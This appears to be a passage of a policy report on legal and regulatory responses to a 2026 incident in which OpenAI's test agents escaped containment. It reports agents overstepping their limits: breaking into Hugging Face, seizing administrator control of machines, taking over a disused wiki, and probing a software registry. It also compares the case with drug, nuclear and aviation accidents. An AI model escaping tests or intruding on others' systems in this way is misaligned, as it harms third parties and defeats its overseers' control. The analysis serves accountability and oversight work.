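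Companies may respond by promising less. A California lawsuit made Nike say less publicly, but only for a few years. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that Nike could face an unfair-competition suit over public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report and limited its public statements in California. It settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, and in 2005 it published a report that named more than 700 of its suppliers' factories and was much easier for outsiders to check.

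Frontier developers are less free than Nike to stop disclosing their practices, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework. They can still make it vaguer. A lawyer might change "we monitor all training runs" to "we aim to monitor training runs as appropriate", and the law would do little to prevent it. OpenAI showed no sign of weakening its commitments this way during Bonta's investigation. It published specific figures that a court could later test, such as a 35-second limit for halting its models. But it did so before the outcome of the suit was known, and a large penalty could change its lawyers' advice.

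Deception law works best on companies that must disclose specific facts. If California had required developers to publish every escape from a test environment, OpenAI could not have disclosed 27 incidents and withheld the others, and vague language would not have helped it. Without such a duty, a lawsuit like Bonta's punishes companies that break a clear promise but not those that never made one.

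OpenAI had faced this type of claim before the accident. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued it on 1 June 2026 for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) called this the first state-led suit against the company. But the accident gave Bonta the facts for a case about testing, where no product had reached a customer.

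### The class action and the autonomy defence

Private plaintiffs have also filed a class action over the break-in under California's computer-crime law, which lets owners of computers or data sue someone who gained access without permission if the owners suffered damage or loss. The known damage was small, which limits the value of the case. People who were only alarmed would not have much of a claim.

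The plaintiffs' other difficulty is that the law applies only to someone who "knowingly" gains access. No OpenAI employee knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face. The plaintiffs might argue that the agents knew what they were doing and that OpenAI is responsible for them, as an employer is for its staff. But courts have never settled whether a program can know something in the legal sense, or whether its knowledge counts as the knowledge of the company that runs it.

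California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't defend itself in court by arguing that its agents acted on their own. The law matters for the first step from accident to regulation, where people decide what caused the harm.

AB 316 leaves other defences in place, however. A company may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. The computer-crime law's requirement to prove knowledge also remains. Foreseeability is the most important defence for OpenAI, which helps explain why Bonta devoted so much of the complaint to it. OpenAI's description of July as an "outlier scenario" therefore matters legally, because a rare combination of circumstances seems harder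 to foresee than an escape that followed a series of smaller ones beginning in May.

### What a court could order

If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test, keep its agents off the internet and let an outside expert inspect the results. The judge could also let that expert stop a test. OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed, so the order would be the fifth level of outside control, though only for OpenAI and only while the order lasted. It would meet the criterion for ending self-governance, although no legislature had voted for it. Most suits of this kind end in a settlement, which could impose the same terms sooner.

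Bonta has more influence over OpenAI than over other developers. In October 2025 the company made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then let its restructuring go ahead. No other developer needed that permission. An order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta, though their lawyers would study it. Bonta would have to sue each company and prove each case separately, and he might have a weak case against a developer that had promised little.

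The courts are also slow. In 2000, a group of California local governments sued makers of lead paint, and they eventually won on the theory that the companies had created a public nuisance by promoting a product they knew was poisonous. In 2019, the companies agreed to pay $305 million. Nineteen years is a very long time in frontier AI. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but Bonta would have to show that the danger continues. OpenAI would answer that it has rebuilt its monitoring since July, and Bonta would point to the model that escaped in September.

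Even a determined judge may not be able to make a company safe. After a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people, a jury convicted the utility of federal crimes, and it spent five years on probation under Judge William Alsup. Alsup took an unusually close interest, down to how the company trimmed trees near its power lines. When the probation ended in 2022, he acknowledged that it had failed, as the utility had started at least 31 wildfires in that time, killing 113 people. Power lines are much easier for a judge to understand than reinforcement learning, and Pacific Gas and Electric already had a state regulator with its own engineers.

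Courts are therefore a poor substitute for a licensing law. They can take safety decisions away from one developer after an accident, but they can't set a standard for the whole industry beforehand. They may be more useful for uncovering facts that, according to Bonta, OpenAI has withheld from investigators. Legislators in Sacramento and Washington have been writing bills without knowing what happened in the 50 or so incidents that OpenAI never described, or who decided to restart the tests on 7 July. The lawsuit could uncover both if it survives OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed, because Bonta's lawyers could then ask a judge to force the company to hand over internal records and could question its executives under oath.

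## The European Union: how binding rules applied to the accident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Union already had a binding law on frontier AI, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. Developers of the most capable models have had duties under the act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. Europeans therefore argued more about whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test than about whether to pass a law.

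### Duties and the Code of Practice

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), developers of these models must evaluate them, manage the risks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

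The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). A developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and test its models against that standard. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

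OpenAI signed the whole Code, while Meta refused to sign. Developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and signing does not prove compliance.

Signatories also accept much more demanding rules on incident reports than California's, which require little more than a short statement. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a report must include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective measures and an analysis of the root cause. The developer must update the report every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Such a report could help explain how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine, although the developer would be analysing itself.

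### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report it, but might not require companies to report future incidents.

The reporting duty applies to developers whose models are on the EU market. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that Sol is available in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents that involved it.

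The Act exempts research, testing and development, but only before a model goes on the market. Sol was already on sale, so on a plain reading the exemption did not cover OpenAI's use of it in an internal test.

The incident also has to be serious. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

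| What the incident led to | First report due | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (in the Code only) | 5 days | Yes |
| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | Probably not, since the known damage was small |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | Possibly, if the agents read personal data |

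The break-in clearly fits the Code's extra category, because the agents gained administrator-level control of several clusters of another company's machines. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face around 20 July, so its first report was due by about 25 July.

The case is much weaker under the Act's own list. The best argument concerns personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right in the EU. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, explains that a data breach with no human attacker is still a data breach under European law. But the only customer records the agents are known to have read were operational metadata connected with search queries, and this metadata may not have identified anyone. A developer that had not signed the Code could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

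Still, under the EU definition, nobody has to decide whether OpenAI lost control of its agents or whether the agents deceived it, which are the hardest questions under the American definitions.

The duty to report therefore depended on OpenAI having signed the Code and included a released model in the test, both of which it did for other reasons. If every agent had run on the research model, the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same, but it would have been doubtful whether OpenAI had to report it. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters's analysis for the German think tank cep, concludes that even the real event probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. That overlooks Sol, which had been released, but it is a fair description of the next accident if a developer tests only unreleased models. Küsters adds that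 the gap is built into the law, because the most demanding tests by definition happen before release.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that using a model internally "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each incident separately. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a narrower position that an unnamed official gave Euronews in October. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, and that this had happened at Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

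Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's wording mostly supports him. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and breaking into a server is not supplying anything. The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of such tests describes a planned trial, and July's attack was not one.

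The Commission has better arguments in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret EU laws. One recital exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but only if they do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. Another refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the research model and Sol came from the same run, the Commission could argue that the research model was already on the market. OpenAI has described the two as similar in size, but that does not establish that they came from the same run.

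Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a sensible aim for the law, but developers also need to know beforehand whether it applies to them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case decisions do not give them enough certainty. He thinks the EU will have to update the law if the exemption turns out to be broad.

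Even if the Commission won, a large gap would remain, because the official reads the Act as applying only after a model has escaped and done something that affects Europe. When OpenAI discovered the Artifactory takeover on 5 July, the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it to the AI Office. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models in-house first, often with fewer safeguards, which would make this gap more important over time.

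### Smaller incidents and the limits of reporting

Two other cases show how much the system depends on the developer's judgement. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed this in September and said the agents had also tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, and suggests the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

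If OpenAI's account is correct, its reading was probably right, since harmless use of a public website is not a serious incident under the Act or the Code. But this means the EU rules, like California's, leave out many near misses.

In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it as a message board for two months, making about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report, whereas Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Outside researchers found the activity, and tighter deadlines would not help a developer report an incident it hasn't noticed.

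### What the AI Office can order

Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand information and gain access to models for evaluation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can also require a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which reproduces the law, lists the power to restrict models on the European market, although Scannell told MLex that the office cannot do this.

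Scannell's argument about what happens if a developer refuses is stronger. The law uses the word "requesting" for these measures, and the main penalty for refusing is a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Scannell also doubts that a restriction would matter much if people could still reach the model online. That is a serious problem for open-weight models, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can block European customers fairly easily.

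Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three outside investigators had already been unable to get through the records of one accident without help from an AI model, and the unit has to supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

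### What the Commission did after July

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that these first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The requests also asked how companies train their models, so they were not only a response to the accident.

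Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, which needed OpenAI's invitation, the Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with incomplete information.

Politicians made broader statements. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Five days later, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement on the website of Finland's president, referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The leaders of 21 countries and the Commission backed the statement, which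 calls for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

The accident clearly influenced that statement, which was not binding. Virkkunen, who would have a large say in any new EU law, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports. But that week the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, told her that developers' safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Euronews.

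By early December, the Commission had announced no fine, order or finding of a violation against OpenAI or Anthropic. That is weak evidence that it was reluctant to act, because EU enforcement is usually slow. The Commission took two years to fine Elon Musk's social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The break-in also happened before the enforcement powers began, which could make it harder to punish OpenAI for its conduct in July.

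### How much self-governance remains

European and American developers still write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to match the Code and based it on its Preparedness Framework, whose rules were probably too weak in July. Each developer chooses the thresholds in its framework, and the AI Office can then challenge the framework if it falls short of the law.

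A developer also doesn't need permission to release a model. In July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market, but the developer arranges the evaluation and decides whether the result is good enough. Under the Code, independent evaluators should usually take part, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU's own expanded testing capacity is not due until 2027.

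The power to restrict or withdraw a model is nevertheless the fifth level of outside control. Someone outside the company can now overrule its judgement that a model is safe enough to sell in Europe. For those sales, self-governance formally ended on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had set two years before the accident. The developer can still offer the same model outside Europe, and its unreleased models, including the kind that did most of the damage in July, remain largely under its own control.

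The change depends on how willing the AI Office is to use its powers. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer work through concerns, and to use formal powers only if these fail. Such talks can leave most decisions to the developer. However, if a developer offers safety measures during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make the offer binding. OpenAI's new monitoring and its system for shutting down models would be obvious candidates for such an offer. But OpenAI has little reason to give up its freedom to drop these measures unless it expects the Commission to demand something more burdensome.

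## A poisonous medicine in 1937 and a reactor accident in 1979

By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, too little time to judge how an accident affects the law. Two older American accidents have had decades to take effect, and their results were nearly opposite. After a medicine killed about 100 people in 1937, drug makers lost the freedom to decide for themselves whether a new product was safe to sell. After a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry built a system of self-governance it had lacked, even though a regulator could already shut its plants.

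### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors in the 1930s used sulfanilamide in tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. Massengill began shipping it in early September, and by mid-October doctors were reporting deaths from kidney failure. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

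A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but federal law required neither. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could legally sell a toxic medicine as long as the label was accurate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize Massengill's product only for misbranding, because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant a solution containing alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for recovering it.

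The agency put nearly all its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. With help from state officials, doctors and the press, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that this saved as many as 4,000 lives.

The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, regretted the deaths but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." He argued that his staff had made no manufacturing error and could not have foreseen the result. The second claim was false, since scientists had already published evidence that the solvent was toxic. But Massengill had broken no safety rule, because none existed. The same was probably true of OpenAI in July 2026, except that OpenAI had written its own rules.

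### A bill that had been waiting since 1933

In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law. The law professor David Cavers, who helped draft the first version, recounts the bill's history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The food, drug and cosmetics industries had members in every congressional district and fought the bill hard. Newspapers depended on these industries for advertising and mostly ignored the bill. In five years the *New York Times* put it on the front page once, when there was a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The bill nearly passed in 1936 but died because the House and Senate could not agree on which agency should police drug advertising.

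Even so, Cavers wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". Companies depended on consumers' goodwill and feared that defeating the bill outright would do them more harm than good, so they concentrated on narrowing it.

None of the earlier bills would have required a company to get a new drug reviewed before selling it. The drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after products went on sale. Cavers thought that licensing would have protected consumers much better but that Congress would never have accepted it. He also doubted that the government yet knew how to run a general licensing system for food and drugs. He thought the poisonings could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, though the FDA would have had stronger legal grounds to seize the bottles.

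The deaths led Congress to add the missing provision. Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs before the end of 1937. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, which a House committee added to the main bill. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

Even after 100 deaths, the reformers won easily only on the provision that would have prevented those deaths, and the disaster did much less for the rest of the bill. In March 1938 Congress gave control over drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties than the drafters wanted and had much of the industry's support. In June the House approved a clause on court review that apple growers wanted because they disliked federal limits on pesticide residues. Henry Wallace, the secretary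 of agriculture, had said he would rather keep the old law than accept that clause, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened it.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which uses the 1938 act as its case, describes a common account of how regulation begins, in which a dramatic event stirs up the public and the outcry forces politicians to act. Cavers's evidence only partly fits that account. The press did report the poisonings, and one mother wrote to Roosevelt about her daughter's death. But five months after the act passed, Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about it. The Senate had passed Copeland's new-drug bill without debate. Much of the pressure seems to have come from a few legislators and the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, who had been asking for a stronger law for years and used the deaths to show why he needed it.

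### From a right to object to a duty to approve

Under the 1938 act, a company with a new drug had to send the FDA its safety tests, along with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The agency could extend that period to 180 days and could refuse the application if the evidence did not show the drug was safe when used as the label directed.

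This was a weak form of approval in advance, which is the highest of the six levels of outside control, and it ended self-governance over the safety of new drugs. But a busy or timid agency could let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing. *New Rules for New Drugs* explains that until 1962 a company could market a new drug unless the FDA objected, and that afterwards the company needed the FDA's approval.

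The reason for the change was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in Europe and elsewhere. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors in Germany connected the drug with the birth defects. The 1938 act had therefore worked, though it had depended on one official's persistence under heavy pressure from the company.

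The act worked less well on drugs that a company called experimental. While Richardson-Merrell waited for an answer, it gave more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it described as clinical trials. Many patients did not know they were taking an unapproved drug, and some of their babies were among the victims.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices. Once again, a bill was already before Congress when the scandal broke, though Kefauver's colleagues had weakened it by the time newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a stronger version within three months. The new law required the FDA to approve drugs before they were sold, gave the agency more control over human trials, and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Reformers already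 wanted the effectiveness requirement before the scandal. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that effectiveness had not been an issue with thalidomide.

Thalidomide is a good example of a warning shot bringing about regulation, because Congress tightened the law after a disaster that the United States had mostly escaped. But other countries had suffered the full disaster, and Americans could see photographs of the children. Getting from the 1938 act to requiring full approval of drugs also took 24 years and this second drug disaster.

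### What failed at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, water-purifying equipment malfunctioned at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The malfunction interrupted the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

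The operators did not realise this. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed, and no instrument showed directly how much water covered the reactor's core. Dozens of alarms were going off at once. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and inferred that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply that would have protected the core. Engineers established years later that about half of the core had melted.

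The containment building kept in nearly all the radiation. According to *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, a federal team estimated that the release would eventually cause about one fatal cancer among people living within 50 miles. But for several days nobody knew whether the situation would get worse. The governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. In May at least 65,000 people protested in Washington. Polls by the *New York Times* and CBS found that support for building more nuclear plants had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent a week after the accident. Yet in a Gallup survey the same month, 65 per cent opposed closing the plants already running.

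### Who was to blame

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, finished its first investigation in July and attributed the accident largely to the operators. The operators had followed misleading instruments and poor training, so this looks like what Elish later called a moral crumple zone.

President Jimmy Carter had meanwhile appointed an independent commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It had six months, took more than 150 depositions and reported in October. Its members agreed that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. Besides the operators' mistakes, they blamed shallow training, a confusing control room, managers who did not act on what they knew about safety problems, and an NRC that sometimes put the industry's convenience first.

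The Kemeny Commission also found that a very similar sequence had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator closed a backup valve in time. Neither the NRC nor Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, effectively warned other plants. Both organisations also received drafts of an engineer's report on how the pressuriser could mislead operators, but did not pursue them. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they saw agents reach the internet in May 2026 and let the tests continue, although the warning they ignored came from inside their own company.

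The commission proposed 44 reforms. Its members seriously considered halting new construction permits, but the idea narrowly failed to win a majority. Carter's advisers endorsed 38 of the proposals. They rejected the most controversial one, which would have replaced the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter instead removed the chairman and asked for stronger powers for the next chairman.

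The NRC's practices changed more than its structure. It paused licensing, sped up a programme to place full-time inspectors at every plant, and ordered better instruments and operator training. From August 1980 it refused to license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. It also fined the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000, then a record, though the fine would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. Most of this required no new law, because Congress had given the NRC its licensing powers long before the accident.

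### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

The heads of the nuclear utilities formed a joint committee within two weeks of the accident. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which started work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million and plans for 200 professional staff. According to *Three Mile Island*, they feared that one more serious accident, at any company's plant, might destroy the whole industry. They also wanted to limit the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation into our management", when the NRC was taking a new interest in how companies ran their plants.

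INPO evaluates each plant roughly every two years. Its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spend about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews and comparing what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. The team reports its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant, currently from 1 for the best to 4 for a plant with serious problems. INPO also accredits training programmes. It collects reports of mishaps from all the plants and circulates the lessons, which nobody had done properly after Davis-Besse.

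INPO cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor, and it does not publish its grades. But the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and few want to explain a poor grade, such as a 4, to peers whose businesses they are endangering. A scholar quoted in *Three Mile Island* called this "management by embarrassment".

A bad grade can also cost a utility money. The utilities own a mutual insurance company, founded in 1980, that covers every American nuclear plant. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. It has a good reason to do this, since the utilities all pay when one of them has an accident.

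The NRC is the last resort when INPO's peer pressure fails, and its closure of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania made that pressure much more persuasive. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators routinely slept on duty, and it shut the plant for two years. INPO then pressed the owner's board to replace the company's top executives, and this time it succeeded.

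### Rees and the critics

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known defence of INPO. The title refers to the companies' shared fate, and the book describes the "surprising success of self-regulation" in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling before 1979. It draws on well over 100 interviews, so it is strong evidence of how executives and inspectors thought the system worked.

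The plants' records also improved. American reactors produced power 50 to 60 per cent of the time in the 1970s and 70 per cent a decade later. Emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation all fell after the mid-1980s. How much INPO contributed is hard to know, because the NRC tightened its rules at the same time and every plant was subject to both. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to government enforcement after the accident, and to the protesters who had learned enough engineering to find faults in individual plants.

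Other critics doubted that the government was checking enough. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, criticized the NRC for not verifying 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators said they had made. This is also a problem for Rees's argument. If regulators were taking the industry's word about safety improvements, the outside pressure that helped INPO was weaker than it looked.

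INPO's secrecy is the other common complaint. Its defenders say that plant staff would be less candid if their admissions might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, which is probably true. But people who live near a reactor cannot find out its grade. A public-interest group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential. The secrecy matters more because the system can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

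### Comparing the accidents with July 2026

| | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 100, many of them children | None at the time; perhaps one later cancer death | None |
| Visibility | Named victims in 15 states | Evacuation and days of national news | Mostly company reports and logs |
| Was a bill ready? | Yes, but without safety review before sale | No, though a licensing law was in force | Yes, the FRONTIER Act |
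| Existing regulator | FDA, with little power over unsafe drugs | NRC, which could refuse licences and shut plants | No American agency with power to stop a test |
| Danger to other firms | Small | Severe | Limited so far |
| Main result | Review before sale, within eight months | Stricter regulation, and INPO within a year | Voluntary accord; federal bills pending |

The AI accident looks most like the drug disaster on the third and fourth rows. The government lacked the power it needed, and legislators had drafted the FRONTIER Act before the accident. Its sponsors then revised it, much as Copeland and Chapman added their clause on new drugs. But in 1937, 100 people had died, the industry expected some kind of law, and the president was willing to sign one. In 2026, nobody had died and the president opposed regulation. The deaths were probably the most important difference, since Copeland's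 bill had also been stuck for four years before people died.

The AI accident's physical consequences were closer to those of Three Mile Island, where the harm was small and people feared what might have happened. But the AI accident, which involved Hugging Face, caused much less fear, and nobody had to decide whether to evacuate their children.

The companies' response also resembles the nuclear industry's. The outside auditors and board committees in the September 2026 commitments would do some of INPO's work. But INPO chooses its own inspectors and grades every plant on the same scale, and each executive knows the other plants' grades. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor, and its competitors may never see the findings. The larger difference is that no American regulator backs up the accord. Peach Bottom suggests that without one, even a well-run industry body would struggle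 to correct the developer that most needs it.

AI developers are also less dependent on one another than the utilities were. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies. Metropolitan Edison's customers could not switch to a safer nuclear company, so other utilities had little to gain from its disgrace and could lend it their engineers at little risk to themselves. Federal law could also make every reactor owner contribute up to $5 million per reactor towards the damage from a major accident at any plant. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, can move to Anthropic or Google in an afternoon. Its rivals might profit from its accidents, and OpenAI would be reluctant to let their engineers spend two weeks watching its training runs. Anthropic's and Meta's own breakouts gave the developers some common interest, but it will remain weak unless they expect the government to restrict all of them after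 the next accident.

Safety was also more profitable in the nuclear industry than it is in AI. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so many of the habits that prevent accidents also keep it producing electricity. OpenAI's new monitoring may prevent an expensive accident, but it doesn't make the model more productive, and it uses computing power that could have been used to train models or serve customers.

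Drug regulation is an uncertain model for AI for two further reasons. First, a cheap test that posed no danger to the public would have exposed the poison in 1937, whereas the AI accident happened during a test meant to measure the danger. Second, the 1938 act controlled sales. A similar AI law would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, just as the drug law largely failed to cover the thalidomide that Richardson-Merrell gave away as an experiment. A nuclear licence fits better here because a company needs one before it operates a reactor, whether or not it sells electricity. But the NRC licenses a plant that takes years to build and then runs for decades, while a developer may change a model many times during a single training run.

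## The Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise's driverless cars

Aircraft and driverless cars are closer to AI models than medicines or reactors are, because their software can take actions that nobody intended. Software did this in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and in a collision involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). None of these accidents involved an attacker. Unlike OpenAI, both companies needed a government's permission to operate.

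### How software brought down two aircraft

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. It put larger engines on a 1960s design, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards.

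MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to 10 seconds. The pilots could reverse this with switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. To prevent that, they had to cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

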